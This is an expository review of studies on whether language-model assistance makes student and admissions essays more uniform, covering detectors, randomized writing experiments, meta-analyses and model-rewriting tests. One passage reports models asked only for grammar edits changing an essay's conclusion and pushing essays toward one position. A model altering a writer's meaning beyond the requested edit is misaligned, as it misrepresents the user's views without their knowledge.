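The experiments can't show how much of the change in real applications came from AI, though, because that depends on how many applicants used it and how. Suppose revising an essay with AI lowers its variety of ideas by half a standard deviation. The average would fall by a tenth of a standard deviation if a fifth of applicants did this, but by only a hundredth if one in fifty did. Applicants also have more reason than people in an experiment to spend time on a draft, so they may put more of their own ideas and wording back into it.

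The experiments also suggested a reason for the split between words and ideas. In human writing, varied words and varied ideas tend to go together, presumably because writing about a kitchen, a bus strike and a choir requires vocabulary for all three. In the models' writing this link was weaker or even reversed, since a model can use five different words for perseverance without adding another idea. Rich vocabulary is therefore a less reliable sign of rich content, which may help explain why raters found the later essays more creative.

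### Estimating how much of an essay resembles a model's writing

Moon and colleagues compared applicants as a group before and after ChatGPT, while Lee and colleagues tried to estimate the use of language models essay by essay. Their detector compares an essay's words with two collections. One contains human essays from the four admissions cycles before ChatGPT was widely available. For the other, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer the same prompts in the role of a high school student applying to the university's engineering college. They used the prompts in the same proportions as in 29,232 real essays.

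The detector treats each essay as a blend of the two kinds of writing and looks for the share α of model-like text that makes its words most probable. In simplified form,

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left[(1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{human}}(w_i) + \alpha\, p_{\text{model}}(w_i)\right]$$

where *w* stands for the essay's words and the two *p* terms are each word's probability in the human and model collections. Suppose the detector used only a list of fancy words that make up 1 percent of human writing and 3 percent of a model's. In a 600-word essay, it would expect 6 of them from a person and 18 from a model. An essay with 9 would be a quarter of the way from 6 to 18, so it would get an α of 0.25.

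The main difficulty is that unaided writers can score above zero by chance. In this example, about 15 percent of them would use 9 or more of these words and so score at least 0.25. A real detector uses far more vocabulary and makes much smaller errors, but these errors don't cancel out completely because α can't go below zero. An unaided writer who uses few model-like words scores 0, and one who happens to use many scores above 0, so the average for purely human essays is slightly positive. Lee and colleagues adapted a method designed for large collections of text, where such accidents matter less. In their tests on mixtures with known shares of AI text, the detector's estimates were close to the truth, apart from a small positive score for text with no AI in it.

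| | With fee waiver | Without fee waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Average α, 2024 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| Standard deviation | 0.169 | 0.119 |
| Essays with α of exactly 0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Essays with α above 0.13 | 22.7% | 18.7% |

Until 2023 the averages were around 0.03 to 0.05. They rose sharply in 2024 in both groups, but part of each 2024 figure is probably the same background error. If that error stayed the same, the real increase was about 0.05 to 0.07 for applicants with a fee waiver and 0.03 to 0.05 for the others.

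Before ChatGPT, the average score was 0.03 to 0.05, so many essays scored above zero even then. A score above zero, which 60 percent of applicants received, therefore doesn't show that an applicant used AI. Lee and colleagues count everyone above zero as an LLM user in some comparisons, and that group almost certainly includes people who wrote without AI.

The gap between the two groups arises because more of the fee-waiver applicants had high scores, while about the same share of each group scored zero. Lee and colleagues write in their discussion that fee-waiver applicants were 28 percent more likely to be in the high group, but the percentages in their table give 21 percent, and 28 percent is the difference between the average scores. They think poorer applicants may use language models in place of tutors and essay coaches they can't afford. They also suggest that these applicants may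 leave more recognisable traces of AI in their essays. In that case, a higher average might partly reflect less editing rather than more use.

Some contrary evidence on income comes from medical school applicants. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* compares the 2021–22 and 2023–24 cycles. The share of essays that a detector judged more likely than not to involve AI rose by 9.6 percentage points from a baseline of 2.7 percent. The study found no evidence of a link with socioeconomic status. These applicants have already spent several years at university, so differences in family income may matter less to how they write.

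The engineering university's figures may well be too low for both groups. These applicants submitted their essays before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so those who used AI used other models, whose style may not have matched the reference collection. The detector was also trained on essays that GPT-4o wrote from scratch, and an essay that a model only edited may look almost entirely human.

### Did richer and poorer applicants start to write alike?

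In 2020, applicants with a fee waiver used shorter words than other applicants, and their essays had lower complexity scores and higher type-token ratios. By 2024, the two groups' averages had nearly converged, as had the averages of rejected applicants and admitted or waitlisted applicants. Essays by fee-waiver and rejected applicants changed the most, and the detector found the steepest rise in model-like text in those same groups.

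Lee and colleagues call this homogenization, but converging group averages can't confirm Moon and colleagues' finding that individual essays became more alike. Knowing whether the spread of scores within each group shrank from one year to the next would help, but a smaller spread would show only that applicants had become more similar on a measure such as word length.

The timing also weakens the case that ChatGPT caused the convergence, because the gap was already narrowing before 2023. Lee and colleagues mention better access to essay coaching and standardised preparation as possible reasons. They describe the convergence as speeding up after 2023, but their data include only one cycle after that. For example, if a gap shrinks by 2 points every cycle, from 10 to 2, the narrowing hasn't sped up. If it goes from 10 to 9, 8 and 7 and then to 2, it probably has, but a single odd year could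 produce the same numbers.

The gap in admission rates between the two groups shifted markedly in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, probably because many applicants no longer had to submit test scores. That policy also changed who applied. If it brought in more fee-waiver applicants from schools with strong writing teachers, the two groups' averages would converge even if nobody wrote differently.

Another problem with the type-token ratio is that shorter essays score higher on it. Among applicants with some detected AI use in 2024, those with fee waivers wrote about 3 percent less than the others. If that gap was wider in 2020, it may partly explain why fee-waiver applicants' vocabulary seemed more varied early on, and some of the convergence would then be due to a change in length.

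The two studies are consistent in one respect. Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among minority applicants, and Lee and colleagues found them among poorer ones. These groups overlap, and both may include many people who had little help with their essays before 2023. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether fee-waiver applicants' essays became more alike. They could do so with their existing data by comparing only essays that answer the same prompt and reporting the average similarity for each cycle and income group.

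### More applicants, many more similar pairs

The 2024 cycle was early in the spread of AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American public policy master's program from 2020 to 2025. They counted only essays that GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one flagged essay, although the program forbids using AI. The share was 69.3 percent among international applicants and 38.6 percent among domestic ones.

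These figures aren't directly comparable to Lee and colleagues' α, which measures a share of text rather than a share of applicants. Each applicant to the master's program also submits five essays and is counted if any one of them is flagged. But the share of applicants with a flagged essay rose by around 20 percentage points a year after 2022, which suggests that the first admissions cycles after ChatGPT are a poor guide to later ones.

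Similarity between essays can grow even faster than the number of users, because it depends on pairs. Suppose two unaided essays have an average similarity of 0.40, two AI-written essays have 0.60, and one of each has 0.45. If a share *p* of applicants use AI, the average over all pairs is

$$0.40(1-p)^2 + 0.45 \times 2p(1-p) + 0.60\,p^2$$

| Share using AI | Average similarity | Rise |
|---|---|---|
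| 0% | 0.400 | – |
| 10% | 0.411 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.200 |

Five times as many users produce about seven times the rise, because pairs of AI-written essays go from 1 percent of all pairs to 25 percent. With these invented numbers, a study could easily overlook the increase in a cycle when a tenth of applicants used AI, but not a few years later. The calculation assumes that AI-written essays stay as similar to each other as they were at the start. They might become less similar if newer models write more varied essays or if more applicants use AI to revise their own stories instead of asking for new ones.

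## Experiments that give some writers AI and others none

Admissions records don't show which applicants used a language model, and detectors can only estimate who did. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose who may use one. Everyone answers the same questions in the same weeks, so the pandemic, a court ruling or a changing mix of students should affect both groups about equally. Chance can still put more of the fluent writers in one group, but the error this causes shrinks as the groups grow, and the margin of error shows how large it is likely to be.

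Experiments are less realistic, though. Participants usually write for about half an hour, with no course grade at stake, while a proctor watches or a program records their typing. Someone who would let ChatGPT write a whole essay at home might be too embarrassed to do it in a laboratory, or might do it more readily because the researchers have allowed it. The groups are also small, from eight people to about a hundred.

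These experiments have two other limits. They usually randomize only who may use AI, and the participants then choose what to do with it. Also, unlike students in 2021, people who write without AI in 2025 may have picked up habits from years of reading AI text. An experiment measures the effect of having access to AI, which could be smaller than the full change since 2022.

### Writing alone, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT

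Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared two OpenAI models older than ChatGPT. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to continue a text, and gave InstructGPT further training on people's judgements of its answers, as it later did with ChatGPT.

The researchers hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics, such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, each on a different topic and in random order. Pressing the Tab key brought up five suggested continuations of the text. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70 percent, and the models supplied about a third of the characters.

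The essays averaged 368 words with InstructGPT and 381 with GPT-3, against a target of around 300. The choice of model therefore made little difference to length, but these two averages can't be used to tell whether having a model made the essays longer.

To compare the ideas in the essays, Padmakumar and He used a key-point measure:

1. A language model, GPT-3.5, summarises each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average.
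2. A program joins each list into one short text.
3. It compares this text with the key points of every other essay on the same topic from the same group.
4. The average of these comparisons is the essay's score, and the average score of all the essays is the group's.

The main measure of similarity in step 3 was Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. In its usual form, the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), where *L* is the number of words in that series and *m* and *n* are the numbers of words in the two texts. For example, "Parents should limit screen time" and "Schools should limit daily screen time" share "should limit screen time", so they score 8/11, or 0.73.

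Summarising the essays before comparing them removes some differences in style, so the comparison reflects their arguments more closely. But a language model writes the summaries, and it might phrase different points in similar ways.

| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key points that are unique | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Five-word sequences that are unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

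Writing with InstructGPT raised the similarity of key points by 8 percent over writing alone. Similarity was significantly higher with InstructGPT than with GPT-3 or no AI, while the small rise with GPT-3 was not significant. Padmakumar and He found the same pattern when they compared whole essays and when they measured similarity with embeddings instead of shared words.

They also used the recorded keystrokes to trace each key point to the writer or the model. The points that InstructGPT supplied accounted for most of the added similarity. The text that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so there was no sign in these short sessions that the model changed how they wrote.

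The paper also reports lower "lexical diversity" with InstructGPT, meaning more repetition across all of a group's essays together, as in the table's last row. The vocabulary within each essay may not have become less varied, so this result is compatible with the richer vocabulary that researchers found in coursework and admissions essays.

The evidence for the rise in similarity is a little weaker than the significance test suggests. The test treated the essays as independent, but each writer wrote about eight of them, and the similarity of any two essays counts towards both of their scores. But the essays written with InstructGPT had the highest median similarity on seven of the ten topics, so one odd topic can't explain the result.

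### Allowing AI in a 35-minute assignment

Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a larger experiment with students, described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain technology, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. In each time slot, the researchers randomly split the students between two computer rooms, then randomly chose which room could use AI. Students in that room had ChatGPT open on their screens, running GPT-4o. The others could search the web but not use AI. Two proctors in each room checked that students followed the rules.

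The experiment was mainly about learning, but Contractor and Reyes also measured the essays' text. The table gives the effect of being allowed to use AI, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Effect of AI access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text flagged as AI-generated | +22.2 points | 12.8 to 31.6 |
| Length | +0.13 SD | −0.10 to 0.37 |
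| Readability (higher is easier) | +0.06 SD | −0.11 to 0.23 |
| Lexical diversity | +0.11 SD | −0.12 to 0.33 |
| Similarity between essays | +0.003 | −0.011 to 0.017 |

(SD stands for standard deviations. The three measures in these units are each an average of several standardized scores.)

Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 6.6 percent of the text from students who couldn't use AI and 22.2 percentage points more from those who could. No other measure changed significantly.

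The interval for length rules out a rise as large as the one in the Helsinki online course, about three quarters of a standard deviation. But these students had a target of 500 words and a fixed time limit, so they had little reason to write 750. The result doesn't show how much they would write for an open-ended assignment at home.

The interval for lexical diversity is too wide to contradict the coursework studies. Students' posts in American discussion forums became more varied by 0.13 standard deviations, almost the same as the 0.11 in this experiment. Only the forum study, with more than a million posts, was large enough to distinguish such a small change from chance. Contractor and Reyes also measured diversity with the type-token ratio and the share of words used only once. Both measures tend to fall as a text gets longer, so a slight growth in length could have hidden part of an increase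 in diversity.

### How much the null result on similarity rules out

To measure sameness, Contractor and Reyes turned each essay into an embedding and calculated its average cosine similarity to the other essays on the same prompt from the same group. The average was 0.788 without AI, and access to AI raised it by 0.003 (standard error 0.007).

The confidence interval excludes a rise of more than 0.017, or about 2 percent. Essays on the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for essays on the same subject but a different prompt. Allowing AI therefore increased similarity by at most about a quarter as much as giving students the same prompt did. A teacher deciding whether to allow AI in an assignment like this one would have little reason to fear that it would make the essays nearly identical.

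The true interval may be somewhat wider, because the published standard error treats the students' scores as independent. With three subjects and two prompts for each, every group of comparable essays had only about 18 members, and one unusual essay would lower the scores of all the others in its group.

The estimate also covers everyone who had access to AI, whatever they did with it. Of the 107 students allowed to use it, about 70 percent did so, and a research assistant classified their conversations:

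| What students with access did | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Worked with AI, for example by asking for explanations | 46 |
| Had AI do the work | 7 |
| Did both | 20 |
| Only had off-topic conversations | 2 |
| Didn't use the ChatGPT account | 32 |

Only 9 percent of the users delegated the work to AI, and another 27 percent did so in part. Suppose AI raised the similarity among these 27 students' essays from 0.79 to 0.89, and their similarity to everyone else's essays by 0.02. Pairs in which both students had delegated would make up only about 6 percent of all pairs, so the overall average would rise by 0.014. A rise that small is within the confidence interval, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

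Contractor and Reyes also estimate the effect on similarity among students who used AI because they were allowed to. The increase is 0.004, with a standard error of 0.010, so it could be as high as 0.024. This estimate combines all kinds of use, and most of these students mainly wanted explanations. The paper compares students who delegated with those who asked for help on test scores and essay quality, but not on similarity.

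Another possible reason for the null result is that the essays were already very similar. All students writing on a subject received the same introductory text of about 1,300 words, and their essays were more similar to that text (0.814) than to each other (0.788). One carbon capture prompt named the three barriers that students had to discuss. If students are already summarising the same facts in the same order, a language model that does the same can't make their essays much more alike.

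Contractor and Reyes suggest a different explanation, that the prompts were open-ended and allowed many valid answers. This doesn't fit well with the earlier experiment, where InstructGPT made essays about the most important things students learn at school more alike. That question is surely more open than one about three named barriers.

The amount of AI text doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two experiments. Pangram flagged about 29 percent of the text from Middlebury students with access to AI as AI-written, and InstructGPT supplied 32 percent of the characters in the essays written with it. These figures aren't fully comparable, since the first is a detector's estimate and the second comes directly from keystroke records. But they make it hard to argue that the Middlebury students used too little AI for an effect to appear.

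### When writers choose how much help to take

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the amount of AI help matters a great deal. The researchers recruited 100 American adults online to answer "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with GPT-4o-mini available. They then split the second group into 28 light users, who said the model had written less than 40 percent of their text, and 27 heavy users. The conversation records supported the light users' reports.

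On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while the light users' essays were scattered among those written without AI. This suggests that heavy use makes essays more alike and light use doesn't. The map is only a rough guide to the size of the effect because it was made with t-SNE, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. The method is good at keeping similar essays close together, but it can distort the distances between clusters and how tight they look.

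The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI. This difference is relative, so if 30 percent of essays written without AI took no side, about 51 percent of heavy users' essays would. Heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns, probably because they drew less on personal experience.

A large rise in the share of neutral essays may increase agreement between writers only slightly. Suppose 30 percent of unaided essays were neutral and the rest were split evenly between yes and no. Two essays picked at random would then take the same position 34 percent of the time. If the neutral share rose to 51 percent, with the rest still evenly split, two random essays would agree 38 percent of the time.

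A more serious problem is that participants chose for themselves whether to use AI heavily. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Only the comparison between all 55 people with access and the 45 without was randomized. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as people without AI, the increase for the whole group with access would be about 34 percent, half the headline figure. The evidence that heavy users' essays were more alike has the same weakness.

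In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned only 24 students, eight to each of three levels of AI access. The students had to write at least 300 words on whether colleges should encourage people to study what interests them. One group had no AI, another could send three requests to a chatbot that gave short, general advice, and the third could use a chatbot without limits.

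| | No AI | Limited | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 329 | 439 | 383 |
| Average minutes | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Root type-token ratio | 8.96 | 9.44 | 9.56 |
| Similarity to the chatbot's replies | – | 0.444 | 0.552 |

Both groups with AI wrote more than the group without it, and the group with limited access wrote the longest essays. Each group had eight people, so one student writing 400 extra words would raise the average by 50, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The groups with AI also spent longer on the task. Students with limited access wrote about 16 words a minute and those without AI about 15, so the extra time could explain most of the difference in length between those two groups.

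The vocabulary scores don't show that AI led students to use more varied words. Like the corrected ratio in the forum study, the root type-token ratio usually rises as an essay gets longer. Under Heaps' law with *b* = 0.8, the added length alone would raise the score from 8.96 to about 9.77 in the limited group and 9.38 in the unlimited group. One group's actual score was lower than predicted, and the other's was higher.

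Christenson and colleagues measured how closely each essay resembled the chatbot replies its writer had received. Essays from the unlimited group were closer to those replies, but the difference was not significant. This measure doesn't show whether students' essays resembled each other, since two students could ask for different things and each copy the replies closely.

### Longer essays from students who ask more questions

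*NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed records of 77 American college students who could choose how to use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) while writing essays about automation. The essays had no minimum length and averaged 382 words, with a standard deviation of 235, so some students wrote several times as much as others.

Students who asked ChatGPT more questions wrote longer essays. The rank correlation was 0.485, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Their essays were also harder to read. But every student had access to ChatGPT and decided how much to use it, so these figures don't show that the questions made the essays longer.

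Effort is an obvious alternative explanation. The number of questions was just as strongly correlated with the time students spent (0.493), and students who work longer have more time both to ask questions and to write. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between length and time, the correlation between questions and length would fall to about 0.32 among students who spent equal time. An earlier paper from the same team also found that ChatGPT users wrote longer essays, but the two datasets may overlap, so the results may not be independent.

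The records also show how uneven AI use was:

- 37 students wrote nearly all of their final text themselves, and 26 of them kept no words from ChatGPT.
- 15 mixed their own text with ChatGPT's in roughly equal parts.
- 14 pasted in an essay from ChatGPT and changed little or nothing.
- 11 wrote a draft and then replaced most of it with ChatGPT's text.

About a third of the students therefore handed in essays that ChatGPT had mostly written. But as with the revised admissions essays, the essays by the 11 students who started with their own draft may well have been less alike than the essays by the 14 who didn't. One student wrote three paragraphs and then asked ChatGPT to develop them, and it added a new idea that went straight into the final essay. The data are public, so other researchers could compare the essays within each group.

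### A widely publicised study with a weaker result on sameness

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is best known for its measurements of brain activity, but it also includes an analysis of the participants' essays. The researchers divided 54 participants into three groups. One group wrote with a language model, one with a search engine and one without any tools. Each participant completed three sessions in the same group.

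The researchers compared the names, short sequences of words, and topics in the essays. They report in the abstract that these "showed within-group homogeneity" across the groups, meaning that people in the same group tended to write in similar ways. This does not show that people with a language model wrote the most similar essays, because people who use the same search engine may also find the same examples.

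The groups averaged only 18 people, and the main comparisons covered several kinds of data besides the essays. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of the study. The study adds little to the evidence on whether language models make essays more alike.

### The average effect across 19 studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled estimate as *d* = 0.334, where

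$$d = \frac{\text{average similarity with AI} - \text{average similarity without AI}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average piece made with AI is more similar to other people's work than about 63 percent of pieces made without AI are. The researchers call this a small effect and found no sign that a tendency to publish only positive results could explain it.

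The estimate is only partly about essays. The studies covered open-ended creativity tests, practical idea generation, writing and visual art (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The effect was strongest when people had to suggest solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. There was no strong evidence that the effect differed between the other three kinds of task.

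An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger loss of diversity, with an effect of −0.86. The sign is negative because the effect measures diversity instead of similarity. Pooled estimates can differ this much when they include different tasks and studies, so neither number reliably predicts the effect on a student essay.

### Do the experiments really disagree?

The experiment with InstructGPT found a statistically significant rise in similarity between essays, and the one with GPT-4o did not, but the true effect could be about the same size in both.

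By a rough calculation, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would fit both experiments. With 100 essays in each group, a difference has to be at least about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant under the kind of test that Padmakumar and He used, so their estimate must have been at least that large. Contractor and Reyes's standard error and sample size imply that a rise of 0.017, the top of their interval at Middlebury, is roughly 0.33 standard deviations. The pooled estimate of 0.334 is right at that upper limit.

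There may still be real differences between the experiments, and researchers have tested the possible reasons to very different degrees.

**The model.** This explanation is the best tested, because Padmakumar and He gave the same writers two models through the same interface. The models supplied similar amounts of text, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. InstructGPT's training on human feedback is a plausible reason, since earlier research found that such training makes a model's output less varied. Both models are now obsolete, and none of the experiments with students used a model released in 2026.

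In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy and light users of AI differed sharply, but they had chosen how much to use it. The experiments with old admissions essays come closer to testing whether the type of use matters. In those experiments, revising essays with AI led to less sameness than generating them. Christenson and colleagues varied access to AI at random but didn't compare students' essays with each other.

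The evidence on how the task changes AI's effect comes from comparing studies that also differ in their participants, models and measures. The pooled results suggest that AI has more effect when a task has narrow limits. If so, AI should have affected the Middlebury essays especially strongly, unless the shared reading had already made them so similar that AI had little left to change. An experiment could test this by giving a shared text to only some of the students.

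Padmakumar and He found the same pattern with shared words and with embeddings, so their result doesn't depend on one way of scoring. Contractor and Reyes used only embeddings of whole essays. These clearly detect differences in subject and prompt, but they might miss that two essays about carbon capture make the same argument. Applying the key-point measure to the Middlebury essays would be an easy way to check.

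A better test of how the type of AI use affects essays would randomly assign students to write alone, to ask a model only for explanations, or to start from a draft the model wrote. It would need to be larger than the existing experiments. Researchers would need about 390 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups.

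## What language models do to an essay

In experiments with human writers, the essay depends on both the model and what the writer decides to keep. Other researchers use two kinds of test without human writers. In a rewriting test, a model revises texts written before ChatGPT, and the researchers compare each revision with the original. In a generation test, models answer a question themselves, often dozens of times.

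### Rewriting old texts

Mak and Walasek had ChatGPT rewrite psychology reports that Warwick students had written before its release. According to the University of Warwick, the rewritten reports changed in tone and style much as student reports did after 2022. As with the old admissions essays, each rewrite is compared with its own original, so the test shows that ChatGPT could have produced the later trend. The university's summary doesn't give the size of the changes.

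*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) tested whether rewriting by language models makes different people's texts more uniform. Three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, following neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

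A program then gave every text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Four concern vocabulary, including the type-token ratio and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. The table shows the change in this score's variance, calculated from the published values.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
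| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, improve grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper's main figure is a 21 to 50 percent reduction in variance. This sounds larger than it is because variance is in squared units. The standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by spread, fell by about 11 to 29 percent. Variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations and rose in the other, which is a fairly convincing pattern, although the smallest fall, for stories that Gemini rephrased, was not statistically significant.

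Text length could explain part of the increase in uniformity. At least two of the five measures depend on length, so a model that trims long abstracts and pads short ones would make the scores more uniform regardless of how it changed the vocabulary. Similar scores are also evidence of similarity in only one aspect of style.

The same team also had models rewrite 2,348 essays by American psychology students, who had written down whatever came to mind and then taken a personality test. A program trained on the original essays predicted whether each writer scored high or low on traits such as extraversion. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.514, its accuracy fell from 0.658 on the originals to 0.602 on the rewritten versions, a loss of about two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

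Some of that loss may only mean that the style was unfamiliar to the program. Sourati and colleagues also looked at individual clues, but their paper overstates some of those results. It lists the link between extraversion and pronouns among those that rewriting made insignificant, but that correlation was already very weak and fell only from 0.064 to 0.055.

### Does the meaning survive?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting changes style but keeps the content. They compared the embeddings of each text and its rewritten version, and 87 percent of the cosine similarities were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of stories and rated their similarity of meaning at an average of 2.97 out of 3.

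Abdulhai and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. On a map of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, and mostly in the same direction, towards essays in favour of self-driving cars.

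The paper reports that this happened even when the models were asked only for "minimal" edits or grammar corrections. But the "minimal" instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't ask for minimal changes. Without the expert's comments, that instruction moved essays by 0.347 with Gemini and 0.240 with GPT-5 mini, while "Revise this essay for grammar" moved them by only 0.039 and 0.051.

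On a second set of embeddings, grammar edits by these two models moved essays about three times as far when the models could see the expert's comments (0.033 and 0.042) as when they couldn't (0.012 and 0.013). The experts had commented on claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models may have acted on that advice. A student who asks for grammar corrections usually has no such comments to include, and in that case the evidence suggests a small change in meaning on average.

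Edits that are small on average can still include some that change an essay's meaning. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A grammar edit with Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and gave the sentence a new ending, which said the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but they give examples rather than a count.

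The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different things of the embeddings. One asks how close each text stays to its own original, the other whether all the texts move the same way. Suppose every original embedding has length 1, and a model adds the same ingredient to all of them, a step of size *s* at right angles to the originals. The similarity between an original and its rewrite is then

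$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

and two essays that started with a similarity of *c* now have

$$\frac{c+s^2}{1+s^2}$$

A model can stay close to every student's draft and still make the drafts a little more alike. With *s* = 0.3, each essay has a similarity of 0.96 to its original, which would pass as unchanged meaning, but two essays that started with a similarity of 0.40 to each other are now at 0.45.

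The increase in this example comes entirely from the shared ingredient. As with the statistics reports that moved towards the models' style, a shift in a common direction doesn't mean that the differences between essays shrank.

A similarity of 0.95 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Admissions essays by different applicants about different lives have an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.89 with the embeddings used in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*. Sourati and colleagues used a different program, so the scales differ, but a high score alone doesn't establish that the meaning is intact. Their human check used stories, which have no thesis to reverse. A rewrite can reverse an essay's position by changing one sentence and leaving the other thirty the same. Rewriting probably preserves an essay's topic, but is less reliable at preserving the writer's conclusion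 and degree of certainty.

### Different models, similar answers

Bruce Maxwell, who teaches computer science at Northeastern University, was grading exams for an online master's course in 2024 when he began to notice the same phrases, word choices and even commas in different students' answers. The students lived all over the country, and he doubted that they had collaborated. He mentioned this to a former student, Liwei Jiang, who decided to test whether AI could be the reason, according to KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'*.

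In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times, including a request for a 30-word essay on global warming. On average, a model's 50 answers had a mean similarity above 0.8 for 79 percent of the questions. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

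The paper compares these figures with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. That comparison makes the figures look extreme, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) went back to the original answers and picked out pairs that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8.

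So a score of 0.75 between two models doesn't show that they produced the same idea. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* itself describes the unrelated pairs as only a guide to the scale.

More importantly, neither study measured how varied people's answers are. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of students might well do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected most participants had submitted text from a language model.

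Other studies have human answers for comparison. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models with stories people wrote for the same Reddit prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the people's, and increasing randomness or telling the models what to avoid did little to make them more varied. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett, who found a similar result on standard creativity tests, even after accounting for differences in how people and models format their answers.

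*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found the same pattern in comments on students' essays. Feedback from six models was 27 to 50 percent more similar than feedback from people, and 48 to 59 percent more similar once the researchers masked superficial differences. Comparisons with people on stories, creativity tests and feedback all show that models' answers are less varied, so the claim is well supported, even though its most famous demonstration is weak.

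### Giving the model an applicant's identity

*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* tests whether students can avoid a generic essay by telling the model who they are. It uses admissions essays that 30,000 applicants wrote before ChatGPT was widely available. Eight models answered the same essay questions twice, first with only the question and then with a real applicant's sex, race, home town and parents' education as well.

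| Pair of essays | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two applicants | 0.882 to 0.889 |
| An applicant and a model | 0.852 to 0.863 |
| A model without the identity and a model with it | 0.952 to 0.957 |

Subtracting these figures from 1 gives a distance. By that measure, the models' essays were only about 40 percent as far apart as the applicants', even though half of the models' essays had a different person's details attached. A classifier could tell the models' essays from real ones almost perfectly.

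The identity barely changed how closely the essays resembled real essays from that group. They became less similar for white, Asian, Latino and Native American or Pacific Islander applicants, and more similar for Black applicants. All these differences are tiny, although statistically significant.

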